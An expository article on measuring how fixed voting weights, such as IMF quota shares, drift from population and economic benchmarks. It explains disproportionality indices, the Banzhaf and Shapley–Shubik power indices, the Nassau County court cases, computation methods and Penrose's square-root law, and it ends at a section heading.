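# Measuring how far fixed voting weights have drifted from actual power and population

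## Formal shares, voting power and population: what is being compared

China produces over 18 percent of the world's output and Japan 3.5 percent, but China holds 6.08 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Japan 6.14 percent. The IMF is a 191-country institution that lends to governments short of foreign currency. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) measures these output shares at purchasing-power parity, which converts each country's GDP at a rate that allows for local prices, so that the same haircut counts for roughly as much in China as in Japan.

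Under the IMF's weighted voting system, members cast different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes when the votes for it reach a set total. Companies do the same with shareholders, and the Council of the European Union has done it with governments. Parliaments do something similar when they give some districts more seats per person than others. The founders of such a body set the shares, which then tend to stay the same while people move and economies grow at different speeds. At the IMF, changing the shares requires 85 percent of the votes, and the United States alone holds about 16.5 percent, enough to block a change. Much of the work of measuring the gap between written shares and current conditions is subtraction, but one first has to decide which two quantities to compare.

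### Four quantities

People who argue about a country's "share" at the IMF may have any of four quantities in mind.

A member's voting weight is the number or share of votes that the rules give it, which anyone can look up. Each IMF member, for example, gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its subscription, measured in the IMF's own unit of account.

Voting power is a member's ability to change the result. Suppose a body has two members, one with 60 votes and the other with 40, and the decision threshold (the total needed to pass a proposal) is 51. The smaller member has 40 percent of the weight but can't change any result. If the threshold rises to 61, neither member can pass anything without the other, even though their votes haven't changed. No register lists voting power, but it can be measured with power indices, which are formulas that turn the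 weights and threshold into a number for each member.

The benchmark share is the share a member would have today if shares followed a chosen standard. It depends heavily on which standard is chosen, and arithmetic alone can't show which one is right. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts India at 8.2 percent of world output at purchasing-power parity in 2025, 18.2 percent of population and 2.5 percent of exports. India's voting weight is 2.63 percent, which is about a seventh of what it would get by population, a third of what it would get by output, and slightly more than it would get by exports.

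The fourth quantity is the influence a member actually exercises. A large member may never need its veto because the others drop a proposal once it objects, and a small member may send a delegate whom everybody listens to. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish this influence from a priori voting power, which follows from the rules alone and ignores who the members are and what they want. They defend the a priori concept against some critics who call it worthless or inapplicable. They also distinguish a voter's potential influence over the outcome, which is voting power in the sense of being able to change the result, from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize.

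Voting theorists and the IMF use some of the same terms differently. Theorists call the decision threshold a "quota", while an IMF quota is a country's subscription. The IMF also uses "voting power" for what theorists call weight, so when the IMF (2026) writes in its *Diriyah Guiding Principles* that quotas and basic votes determine members' voting power, it means their share of the votes. To avoid both ambiguities, Petróczy (2026) uses "weights" and "thresholds" in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*.

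### Gaps from the first day, and drift

*Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) starts from the observation that a member's number of votes and the formal power they carry generally differ. This gap exists from the day the founders sign. If a power index depends only on the weights and the threshold, it stays the same until the weights, the threshold or the membership change, even if members' economies grow or shrink.

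The gap between a weight and its benchmark share can grow even when the rules don't change. China produced 4 percent of world output in 1992, according to *The World in PPP* (2026), a study by the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM). The IMF's figure for 2025 is 19.6 percent. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists China at 6.09 percent of the votes in April of that year, almost exactly its share today. The output and voting figures cover different periods, and statisticians revise purchasing-power estimates, so these numbers clearly show the direction of the drift but not its exact size.

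Drift is this growth over time in the gap between a fixed share and its benchmark share. Write $w$ for the list of fixed shares, $b_0$ for the benchmark shares at the start, $b_t$ for the benchmark shares now, and $D$ for whatever measure of distance one prefers. Then

$$\text{drift} = D(w, b_t) - D(w, b_0).$$

A body that started ten points away from its benchmark and is still ten points away has a gap but no drift. Drift is negative if the benchmark moves towards the weights. Because $w$ holds shares, increasing all members' votes by the same proportion leaves $w$ unchanged. For example, IMF members agreed in December 2023 to raise quotas by half without changing their distribution.

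Neither kind of gap is necessarily a fault. Petróczy describes voting weights as hard to change because they express "some desired disparity". Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, notes that some countries gave certain areas more seats than their population warranted, usually to favour the countryside deliberately. He thinks this must be considered when explaining why certain parties, including Japan's Liberal Democrats and Australia's National Party, kept winning more than their share. Under the IMF's 2026 principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members' shares and avoiding excessive change in any single review. The limit on change means that some lag is deliberate.

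Seat shares that deliberately depart from proportionality can also drift from what was intended. Suppose the drafters of a constitution gave a rural province one and a half times its proportional share of seats, and the province's share of the population then fell by a quarter. The province now has twice its proportional share, which is more than the drafters intended. An analyst measuring drift from the drafters' intentions should use the intended shares as the benchmark, which for that province means one and a half times its current population share. An analyst who never accepted the rural bonus will use current population shares without adjustment. The two analysts will correctly calculate different gaps from the same census.

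### Notation and a running example

A common shorthand for a weighted-voting body puts the threshold first and the weights after it:

$$[\,T;\ w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n\,]$$

A coalition is any group of members, and it wins when their weights add up to at least $T$. For example, $[51;\ 50, 30, 20]$ describes a body with a simple majority rule in which members A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 of the 100 votes. B and C together have 50 votes, one short of a majority.

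Suppose the founders of this body set the votes to match the populations of the day. Since then, A's share of the population has fallen, C's has risen, and B's has stayed the same. The benchmark shares are now 35, 30 and 35 percent, but the votes are still 50, 30 and 20.

| Member | Fixed share | Benchmark at founding | Benchmark now | Fixed share minus benchmark now | Larger of the two divided by smaller |
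|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 1.43 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 1.75 |

Because the gap at the founding was zero, all of today's gap is drift.

### Three measures of distance

The half-sum index adds the absolute differences and halves the total:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - b_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15$$

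Each point that one member holds in excess is a point that some other member lacks, so the full sum counts every point twice and has to be halved. Here, the result means that 15 percent of the votes would have to move from A to C for the shares to match. Political scientists who compare parties' votes with their seats know the formula as the Loosemore–Hanby index. Gallagher expresses it in percentages, from 0 to 100, while *Vulnerability of democratic electoral systems* (2023) uses fractions, from 0 to 1. Petróczy doesn't halve the sum and calls it the Manhattan distance, which is 0.30 here.

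The Euclidean distance squares the differences before adding them, then takes the root:

$$E = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - b_i)^2} = \sqrt{0.0225 + 0 + 0.0225} \approx 0.21$$

Gallagher's least squares index is the same thing with the sum of squares halved first, which gives 0.15 in the example.

The maximal ratio, which Petróczy takes from earlier work by László Csató, picks out the member whose two shares differ by the largest factor, in either direction:

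$$R = \max_i \max\left(\frac{w_i}{b_i}, \frac{b_i}{w_i}\right) = \frac{0.35}{0.20} = 1.75$$

A perfect match gives a ratio of 1. A's surplus and C's shortfall are the same number of points, but C's share is smaller, so C determines the ratio.

Each of these measures leaves something out. The half-sum index does not distinguish a gap concentrated in a few members from one spread over many. Gallagher compares two elections. In the first, one party wins 64 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the votes, and its only rival wins 36 percent with 40. In the second, there are eight parties, four of them one point over their vote share and four one point under. The half-sum index is 4 points in both elections. The least squares index is 4 in the first and 2 in the second, because squaring counts large differences more heavily. The half-sum index still correctly gives the share of seats that went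 to the wrong party, which is 4 percent in both elections.

Neither the half-sum index nor the Euclidean distance adjusts for the size of a member's benchmark share. A party that wins 55 percent of the seats with 50.1 percent of the votes adds exactly as much to either measure as a party that wins 5 percent of the seats with 0.1 percent of the votes, although the small party has fifty times its proportional share and the large one 1.1 times. At the IMF, where dozens of members hold less than a tenth of a percent of the votes, one of them could have several times its benchmark share while barely changing the total.

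The maximal ratio captures that member but reflects no others. Gallagher tried a one-sided version, which counts only over-representation, on 82 elections held between 1979 and 1989. Italy's 1983 election ranked as the most disproportional because a tiny party from the Aosta Valley had won 0.159 percent of the seats with 0.076 percent of the votes. He therefore left out parties with less than 5 percent of the votes. A further problem with the two-sided ratio is that it is infinite whenever any member, however small, has a benchmark share but no votes.

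The half-sum index and the least squares index have a correlation of 0.98 across Gallagher's 82 elections, so it makes little difference which of these two difference-based measures one reports. The one-sided ratio correlates with them at only about 0.5, or a little over 0.8 with the 5 percent cut-off, so reporting it as well makes a good deal of difference. The ratio probably diverges further for a body with many very small members.

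Choosing a measure also means choosing a definition of fairness. In Gallagher's example, five seats are shared among parties with 60, 28 and 12 percent of the votes. The largest-remainders method gives each party the whole seats it is entitled to and any leftover seats to the parties with the largest fractions, so it awards 3, 1 and 1. The d'Hondt method awards 4, 1 and 0. The 3–1–1 split does better on the half-sum index, which largest remainders minimises, scoring 8 points against 20. It does worse on the most over-represented party's ratio of seat share to vote share, which d'Hondt aims to keep down, at 1.67 against 1.33.

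How members are grouped also affects both measures. If A and C in the running example are treated as a single bloc, the bloc has 70 percent of the votes and a benchmark of 70 percent, so the half-sum index drops to zero and the maximal ratio to 1. Merging members can lower either number but never raise it. Colodenco and colleagues put emerging and developing economies at 60 percent of world output and 40 percent of IMF votes, a gap of 20 points. A country-by-country calculation on the same data would therefore give a gap of at least 20 points.

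A summary index can also stay the same while the positions of individual members change. Suppose members A, B and C keep 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes while their benchmark shares move from 40, 40 and 20 percent to 40, 30 and 30 percent. The half-sum index is 0.10 in both cases, so it shows no drift. But B, which was ten points below its benchmark share, now matches it, while C has fallen from its benchmark share to ten points below. Only the signed differences for each member show this change.

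## Power indices: how much a vote can change the result

In the body written $[51;\ 50, 30, 20]$, member B has ten more votes than member C, but the extra ten never change the result. Either of them can pass a proposal with A's help, and without A they can't pass one even together. Distances such as the half-sum index still count B's extra votes when applied to weights. Comparing power with population instead requires a number for each member's power. Theorists calculate it by going through every way the members could vote and counting the cases in which that member decides the result.

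### Counting critical members

A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without it. Three members can form eight coalitions, including the empty one, and three of the eight win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80 | A and B |
| A, C | 70 | A and C |
| A, B, C | 100 | A |

When all three vote together, either B or C can leave and the proposal still passes, but if A leaves, the other two are one vote short. So A is critical three times, and B and C once each.

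Write $\eta_i$ for the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is critical, and $n$ for the number of members. The absolute Banzhaf index divides $\eta_i$ by the number of coalitions that contain the member, and the normalised Banzhaf index divides it by everybody's total:

$$\psi_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

The absolute index is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The normalised index is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

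The absolute index is also a probability. Suppose every other member tosses a fair coin to choose between yes and no. Then $\psi_i$ is the chance that the coins leave the result in member $i$'s hands. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published essentially this measure in 1946 (his first version was half as large), with the votes of countries in a world assembly in mind. He started from how often a voter ends up on the winning side. A voter with no power at all still wins half the time by luck, and power adds to that:

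$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i$$

Here $r_i$ is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B and C. B gets its way in five of eight cases, four of them by luck.

In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace how other researchers overlooked Penrose's work and then reinvented it: the lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965, the political scientist Douglas Rae in 1969, and the sociologist James Coleman in 1971. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) argues that because nobody can say in advance which combinations of votes will come up most often, anyone judging the rules should treat them all as equally likely. Because he was measuring a priori power, he left out inequalities that don't come from the rules, such as a Republican's poor prospects in a heavily Democratic state. He estimated that a New Yorker had 3.312 times as much power over a presidential election as a voter in another part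 of the country.

### What normalising hides

The normalised index is convenient because it adds up to 1, like shares of votes or population, but it loses information. Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), an early version of his 1971 paper, separates the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passed proposals it could have stopped, and its power to initiate action is the share of failed proposals it could have passed by switching to yes. Coleman also measures the body's power to act, which is the fraction of all combinations of votes in which a proposal passes, or 3/8 in the running example.

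| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

A's 1 in the third row is a veto, which nobody could guess from the 0.6 above it.

Normalising can also mislead when the rules change. Suppose the threshold rises to 100, so that all three members must agree. Each is now critical in only one coalition and has an absolute index of 1/4. B had 1/4 before, so its chance of deciding a result hasn't changed. But its normalised index has risen from 0.2 to 1/3, because A's power has fallen and B's 1/4 is now a larger share of the total.

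Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once misread the normalised Banzhaf index themselves. In the body $[11;\ 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]$, the largest member has a normalised index of 11/23. If it takes over the vote of one of the small members, the body becomes $[11;\ 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]$ and the index falls slightly, to 17/36. Nobody loses power by acquiring another vote, so in 1995 they concluded from cases like this that the Banzhaf index was unreasonable. They changed their minds three years later. The absolute index rises from 33/64 to 17/32, as it should, and the normalised index falls only because the sum of all members' absolute indices, by which it is divided, has grown faster.

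### Counting orderings

By then, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), which applied game theory to legislatures and committees. In their method, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

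| Ordering | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orderings, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. One can get the same numbers without listing the orderings, from the formula

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

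where $v$ is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, and $s$ is the number of members in $S$. The bracket equals 1 exactly when $i$ turns $S$ from a losing coalition into a winning one. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which the members of $S$ come before $i$ and everybody else comes after. The absolute Banzhaf index has the same bracket, with $1/2^{n-1}$ in front of every term. The two indices therefore look at the same events and disagree only about how likely each one is.

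Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, uses bargaining to motivate taking account of the order in which members join a coalition, even though their votes are all counted at once. The keenest supporters of a proposal join first. The pivotal member is the least keen of those whose votes the proposal needs, so the others must win it over with concessions. In another version, members have preferred positions along a scale, such as the size of a budget, and the pivotal member is the one whose preferred position becomes the decision. In both versions, members shape the proposal, whereas the Banzhaf index assumes they vote yes or no with equal probability on a proposal set by an outsider.

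### Correcting the weights

The running example looks further from its benchmark when we measure power instead of weight. The half-sum index against current population was 0.15 for votes, but it is 0.25 for the normalised Banzhaf index and about 0.32 for the Shapley–Shubik index. Drift explains only part of these gaps in power, which were already 0.10 and 0.17 when the votes matched the population exactly. Drift added 0.15 on either index, as it did for weights, because the population share moved from A, which already had at least its benchmark share of power, to C, which had no more than its own.

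If the members correct the drift by resetting the votes to the current benchmark of 35, 30 and 35, any two of them can pass a proposal, and nobody is critical in the coalition of all three. Each member then has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/2, and a normalised index and Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. A and C each have five more votes than B but no more power. B still has 30 votes, but its chance of deciding a result has doubled because A has lost its veto.

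B could even have gained power while losing votes. Under $[51;\ 40, 28, 32]$, any two members can still pass a proposal, so B has two fewer votes than at the start but twice the power. Theorists call this the paradox of redistribution. Petróczy cites a 1978 proof by Fischer and Schotter that every weighted voting system with seven or more voters is subject to it, and a 1980 study by Dreyer and Schotter in which 38 IMF members would lose voting weight but gain Banzhaf power under one amendment.

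The paradox appears only when one compares two distributions of votes. Napel notes that within a single weighted body, a member with more votes never has less power than a member with fewer, and the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always rank the members in the same order. But revising an old set of shares also changes the other members' weights, so a member can gain votes and still lose power, or the reverse.

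### Nassau County

Banzhaf's best-known example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island in New York. In 1964 the board had six members with 115 votes between them, and needed 58 to pass a motion. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting*, a teaching text, describes the votes as proportional to the districts' populations. In the notation used here, the board was

$$[58;\ 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]$$

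Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes and could pass a motion. One of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes and could not. So the votes of North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove could never change the result. North Hempstead had no power even though its 21 votes were 18 percent of the total. Each of the three largest had an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a third of the power on either index.

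A slightly higher threshold would have given all six members some power, though in an odd way. The table counts the coalitions, out of a possible 32, in which each member is critical:

| Member | Votes | Threshold 58 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead 1 | 31 | 16 | 16 |
| Hempstead 2 | 31 | 16 | 16 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 2 |
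| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If 60 votes are needed to pass a measure, Oyster Bay and one Hempstead member are one vote short, and any of the small members can supply it. North Hempstead's 21 votes then give it the same voting power as Glen Cove's two.

These counts treat the two Hempstead members as independent. Together they had 62 votes, enough to pass anything, so if they always voted the same way, Hempstead ran the county and Oyster Bay had no power either. A power index can't be used to determine whether two members vote as one.

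New York's highest court took up Banzhaf's argument in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). It held that a legislator's voting power is the ability to affect the passage or defeat of a measure, and it required two counties to produce computer analyses of their plans. Banzhaf reports that the court also held a board's actual voting record irrelevant, because the test was power in theory.

Nassau County later defended a new plan as meeting that standard. According to figures in the New York Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), the town of Hempstead had 56.2 percent of the population and would have 54.6 percent of the voting power on ordinary motions, while Glen Cove had 1.8 percent of the population and would have 5.6 percent of the power. The half-sum index between power and population is about 7.5 points for ordinary motions and 8.6 for those needing two-thirds. The maximal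 ratio is higher for ordinary motions, at 3.1 compared with 2.3, because Glen Cove's excess power was smaller under the two-thirds threshold.

Federal courts were less receptive. Felsenthal and Machover write that American interest in measuring voting power declined after the US Supreme Court turned against weighted voting and required legislative districts of equal size. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the plaintiffs relied on the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Board of Estimate v. Morris*, which had called Banzhaf's method "an unrealistic approach". The county had used weighted voting since 1917.

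Some New York counties still set their votes this way. In *Ontario County Weighted Voting*, the consultancy CGR describes testing about a thousand combinations of votes against the county's 2020 population and choosing two, one for simple majorities and one for two-thirds votes. CGR had to search because a body of a given size has only finitely many patterns of winning and losing coalitions, so usually no set of votes produces exactly the desired powers. Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz (2026) use the county's 21-member board as a case study for a modified Banzhaf index, designed especially for choosing weights when the threshold is fixed.

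### One large voter among many small ones

The two indices often give similar numbers, but Petróczy shows that they can differ widely in a body with one large member and many tiny ones. In the example, the large member has 20 percent of the votes, the others share the remaining 80 percent equally, and the threshold is 50 percent.

| Number of small members | Large member's normalised Banzhaf index | Large member's Shapley–Shubik index |
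|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

With 300 small members, the large member has as many votes as 75 small ones. It decides the result whenever between 113 and 187 small members vote yes. If each small member is equally likely to vote yes or no, the number of yes votes rarely falls outside 120 to 180, so the large member is critical almost every time. A small member is critical only if the others leave the proposal exactly one small vote short. This happens if 112 of the other 299 small members vote yes and the large member does too, or if 187 vote yes and the large member votes no. The chance is about 3.5 in a million. The 300 small members' chances of being critical add up to about 0.001, and the large member's chance is almost 1, so the large member has 99.9 percent of the combined total.

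The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that a member is pivotal when all members are lined up in random order. The large member is equally likely to be in any of 301 places, and it is pivotal in the 75 that have between 113 and 187 small members ahead of them, so its index is 75/301, or 24.92 percent. As the number of small members grows, the index approaches $w/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the large member's share of the votes. For a 20 percent share, this limit is 25 percent.

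The disagreement is about whether the small members' votes are correlated. In 1977 Philip Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index from a model of voting that doesn't use orderings. Every member votes yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On most proposals the small members then lean heavily one way, and the large member's vote isn't needed. Felsenthal and Machover object that this turns the voters into something like clones, which assumes more than the voting rules specify. That seems right as a matter of definition, but treating the votes as 300 independent coin flips is also a strong assumption, and the 99.9 percent figure depends on it completely. If the small members read the same news and share some interests, the large member's vote will be redundant more often than the Banzhaf index implies. Petróczy uses only the Banzhaf index for the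 IMF, citing Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest shareholders in real companies.

One could also drop the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) weights each coalition by its plausibility and applies the method to the German and French parliaments, where some parties refuse to work with others. If A and B in the running example never vote together, and all other coalitions are equally plausible, this version of the normalised Banzhaf index gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4. B has no power, despite its thirty votes, because it could change the result only by voting with A. This method is more realistic when the analyst knows which parties refuse to work together, but its results can change after an election or a quarrel even if the rules stay the same.

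When no member is large, weight is often a decent guide to power. Penrose argued that if the threshold is half the votes and the number of voters keeps growing, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights. His proof was faulty, but Lindner and Machover (2004), in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, prove some special cases. Each voter's share of the weight has to become negligible, so the result doesn't apply if one member keeps 20 percent. In real bodies, power can be close to proportional to weight even with quite few members. In 1787 Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that wrote the US constitution, worried that the large states would have more than their share of power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that for the thirteen states of the time, power would have been almost exactly proportional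 to seats.

### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a voter's influence over the result, which they call I-power, from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, which they call P-power. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman all measured influence. Shapley and Shubik took their index from Shapley's earlier work on games in which players cooperate to win a prize and then divide it, and game theorists commonly interpret the index as an expected share of that prize.

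The Shapley–Shubik index adds up to 1 because it divides a fixed prize among the members. If all members have equal votes, each therefore gets the same share under majority rule and under unanimity, even though each is much less likely to change the result under unanimity. In a committee of five, the absolute Banzhaf index, which measures that chance, is 3/8 under majority rule and 1/16 under unanimity. Equal shares are a sensible answer under both rules if the committee is dividing money, but members learn very little from them if it is deciding whether to go to war.

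Coleman objected that most collective decisions, such as passing a law or a resolution, have consequences for winners, losers and bystanders alike, which the winning side can't divide among its members. Felsenthal and Machover add that bargaining over a prize makes no sense in a secret ballot, because nobody can check whether a partner kept the deal, yet voters there surely have some power. They still regard the Shapley–Shubik index as the best available measure of P-power, but doubt that P-power can be defined coherently.

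Napel matches the index to the type of decision. He suggests the Banzhaf index when an outsider puts a yes-or-no proposal to the members without adapting it to them, and the Shapley–Shubik index when the proposal responds to members whose preferences lie along a scale. For committees that mainly divide up money, he prefers a third measure, the nucleolus, which picks the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition. Many bodies regularly make all three kinds of decision, which is a reason to report two indices and examine where they differ.

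### Computing the indices

Listing every coalition is practical for six supervisors. For the 51 members of the US Electoral College (the states and Washington, D.C.), the Mathematics Democracy Institute puts the number of coalitions at 2,251,799,813,685,248. A computer that checked a billion a second would take about 26 days to check them all. The IMF's 191 members can form about $3 \times 10^{57}$ coalitions, and the same computer would need around $10^{41}$ years.

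The Banzhaf index can be calculated without listing every coalition, because only each coalition's total votes matter. Dynamic programming, which builds a large count out of smaller ones, keeps a table of how many coalitions have each total and adds the members one by one. To count how often the member with 35 votes is critical in Napel's example, $[51;\ 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]$, we start with the empty coalition, which has 0 votes. For each coalition already counted, a new member with $w$ votes can be left out or added, so the new count for each total $t$ is the old count for $t$ plus the old count for $t - w$.

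| Members added so far | 0 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | | | | | |
| 20 | 1 | | 1 | | | | | |
| 20, 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | | |
| 20, 15, 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | 1 | |
| 20, 15, 15, 15 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The large member, with 35 votes, is critical when the others in the coalition have at least 16 votes, enough to win with its support, and at most 50, too few to win without it. The bottom row has 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 such coalitions out of 16, so the absolute index is 11/16. Grouping the 16 coalitions by their vote totals leaves eight totals, which saves little work here. With 191 members the saving is enormous, because the table never needs more columns than there are totals below the threshold. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a second dimension for the number of members in each coalition, since its formula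 depends on $s$.

The best earlier methods took a number of steps proportional to $nT$ to find every member's Banzhaf index, where $T$ is the threshold in whole votes, and $n^2T$ for the Shapley–Shubik index. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, bring these down to about $n + T\log T$ and $nT\log T$. They write the table as a polynomial,

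$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + x^{w_i}\right)$$

in which the coefficient of $x^t$ is the number of coalitions with $t$ votes. Multiplying out the factors one at a time is just the dynamic programming above. They take logarithms instead, which turns the product into a sum, add up the terms, and convert the result back with the fast Fourier transform, a standard quick way of multiplying long polynomials.

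This gives one table for the whole body, and the second trick is to remove a member from it cheaply. In the five-member example, 19 coalitions have at most 50 votes. Some of them include the member with 35, and those correspond to the coalitions of the others with at most 15 votes, of which there are 4. That leaves 15 coalitions without the large member and with at most 50 votes. Four of the 15 are too small for its 35 votes to rescue, and the remaining 11 are the ones in which it is critical, as before. For a smaller member the calculation alternates between subtracting and adding, with more terms the fewer votes the member has, but members with equal votes share a single calculation. (Kakimura and Terai divide by $2^n$ where most writers divide by $2^{n-1}$, so their Banzhaf figures are half the usual ones.)

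Their results bound how the number of steps grows, counting an operation on a very long number as one step. Accounting for the length of the numbers can multiply the work by another factor of $n$. The threshold also has to be reasonably small. Multiplying every member's votes and the threshold by a thousand makes the table a thousand times longer without changing the distribution of power. No known method is fast in every case when the weights have many digits.

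Sampling avoids the table. Irwin Mann and Shapley did this for the Electoral College in 1960, drawing orderings at random and counting how often each state was pivotal. A sample of 10,000 random coalitions will usually put a member's absolute Banzhaf index within a percentage point of the true value. That is precise enough for a large member but useless for a very small one. In the body with 300 small members, a sample that size would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for a given small member's power.

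## Theories of the share each group should have

A power index measures how much power a member has, but judging whether that is too much requires a benchmark. Theorists disagree about the right benchmark when the members are delegates voting on behalf of groups of different sizes. Shares can be equal, as in the US Senate, where every state has two seats, or proportional to population. They can also be less than proportional, so that a larger group gets more than a smaller one, but less per person.

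The European Parliament calls the in-between principle "degressive proportionality". Its definition, set out in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011), requires that no smaller state have more seats than a larger one, and that each member from a larger state represent more citizens than each member from a smaller one. Many formulas meet this definition, including the Cambridge Compromise, which gives every state five seats and distributes the rest by population. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies* (Beisbart and Hartmann, 2010) uses weights proportional to $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is a group's population. An exponent of 0 gives equal weights, 1 gives weights proportional to population, and 1/2 gives weights proportional to its square root.

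For groups of 1, 4 and 9 million people, the benchmark shares are:

| Benchmark | 1 million | 4 million | 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Square root | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Proportional | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |

Suppose these groups belong to a larger body, and the power they hold between them splits 15, 30 and 55 percent. By the proportional benchmark, the two smaller groups have too much power and the largest has too little. By the square-root benchmark it is the other way round for all three. The half-sum index is 9.3 points against proportional shares, 5 against square-root shares and 21.7 against equal shares. (The IMF's formula, which uses economic data, is a benchmark of another kind.)

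### The square-root law

The square root comes from Penrose's 1946 paper on a world assembly. In its model, each nation sends one delegate, who votes as the nation's majority wishes. A citizen decides the assembly's result only if her vote decides her nation's position and her nation's vote decides the result. If nations vote independently, her influence is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

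To find her chance of deciding the nation's position, suppose the nation has $n = 2r+1$ voters and all the others toss fair coins. Her vote matters only if the other $2r$ split evenly, which has probability

$$p_n = \binom{2r}{r}\frac{1}{2^{2r}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi r}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which $r$ people vote yes, and all $2^{2r}$ combinations are equally likely. The approximation comes from Stirling's formula, $m! \approx \sqrt{2\pi m}\,(m/e)^m$. The square root appears because the number of yes votes typically differs from half by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so an exact tie is one of roughly that many likely results.

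The chance that one person decides their group's position is about 1 in 1,253 in a group of 1 million, 1 in 2,507 in a group of 4 million and 1 in 3,760 in a group of 9 million. The largest group has nine times as many people as the smallest, but a person in it is a third as likely to decide its position, so it needs only three times the power for its members to have equal influence. The three groups' powers should therefore be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. If power were proportional to population, a person in the largest group would have three times the influence of a person in the smallest. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* quotes Penrose's warning that proportional weights "would tend to favour large countries".

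The law concerns each group's power, which may not be proportional to its votes. If the three groups form their own body with 1, 2 and 3 votes and a threshold of 4, their normalised Banzhaf indices are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and no other set of votes gives the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 either. Larger bodies come much closer to the intended ratios. In *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, Grimmett (2018) gave 27 EU states votes proportional to the square roots of their populations. Under a simple majority, each state's share of power was within 5 percent of its share of the votes. A threshold of about 62 percent, following a formula by Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, narrowed the difference to 0.3 percent, but it also cut the average state's chance of deciding a result by 38 percent. Grimmett thinks the gain in accuracy is too small to settle the choice, which he would leave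 to politicians.

The measured drift also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the smallest of the three groups grows from 1 million people to 4 million while the others stay the same. If the groups' shares of power matched the proportional benchmark at the start and haven't changed, the half-sum index is now 16.4 points. If they matched the square-root benchmark, it is 11.9 points. The equal-share benchmark changes only when members join or leave.

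### When people in the same group agree

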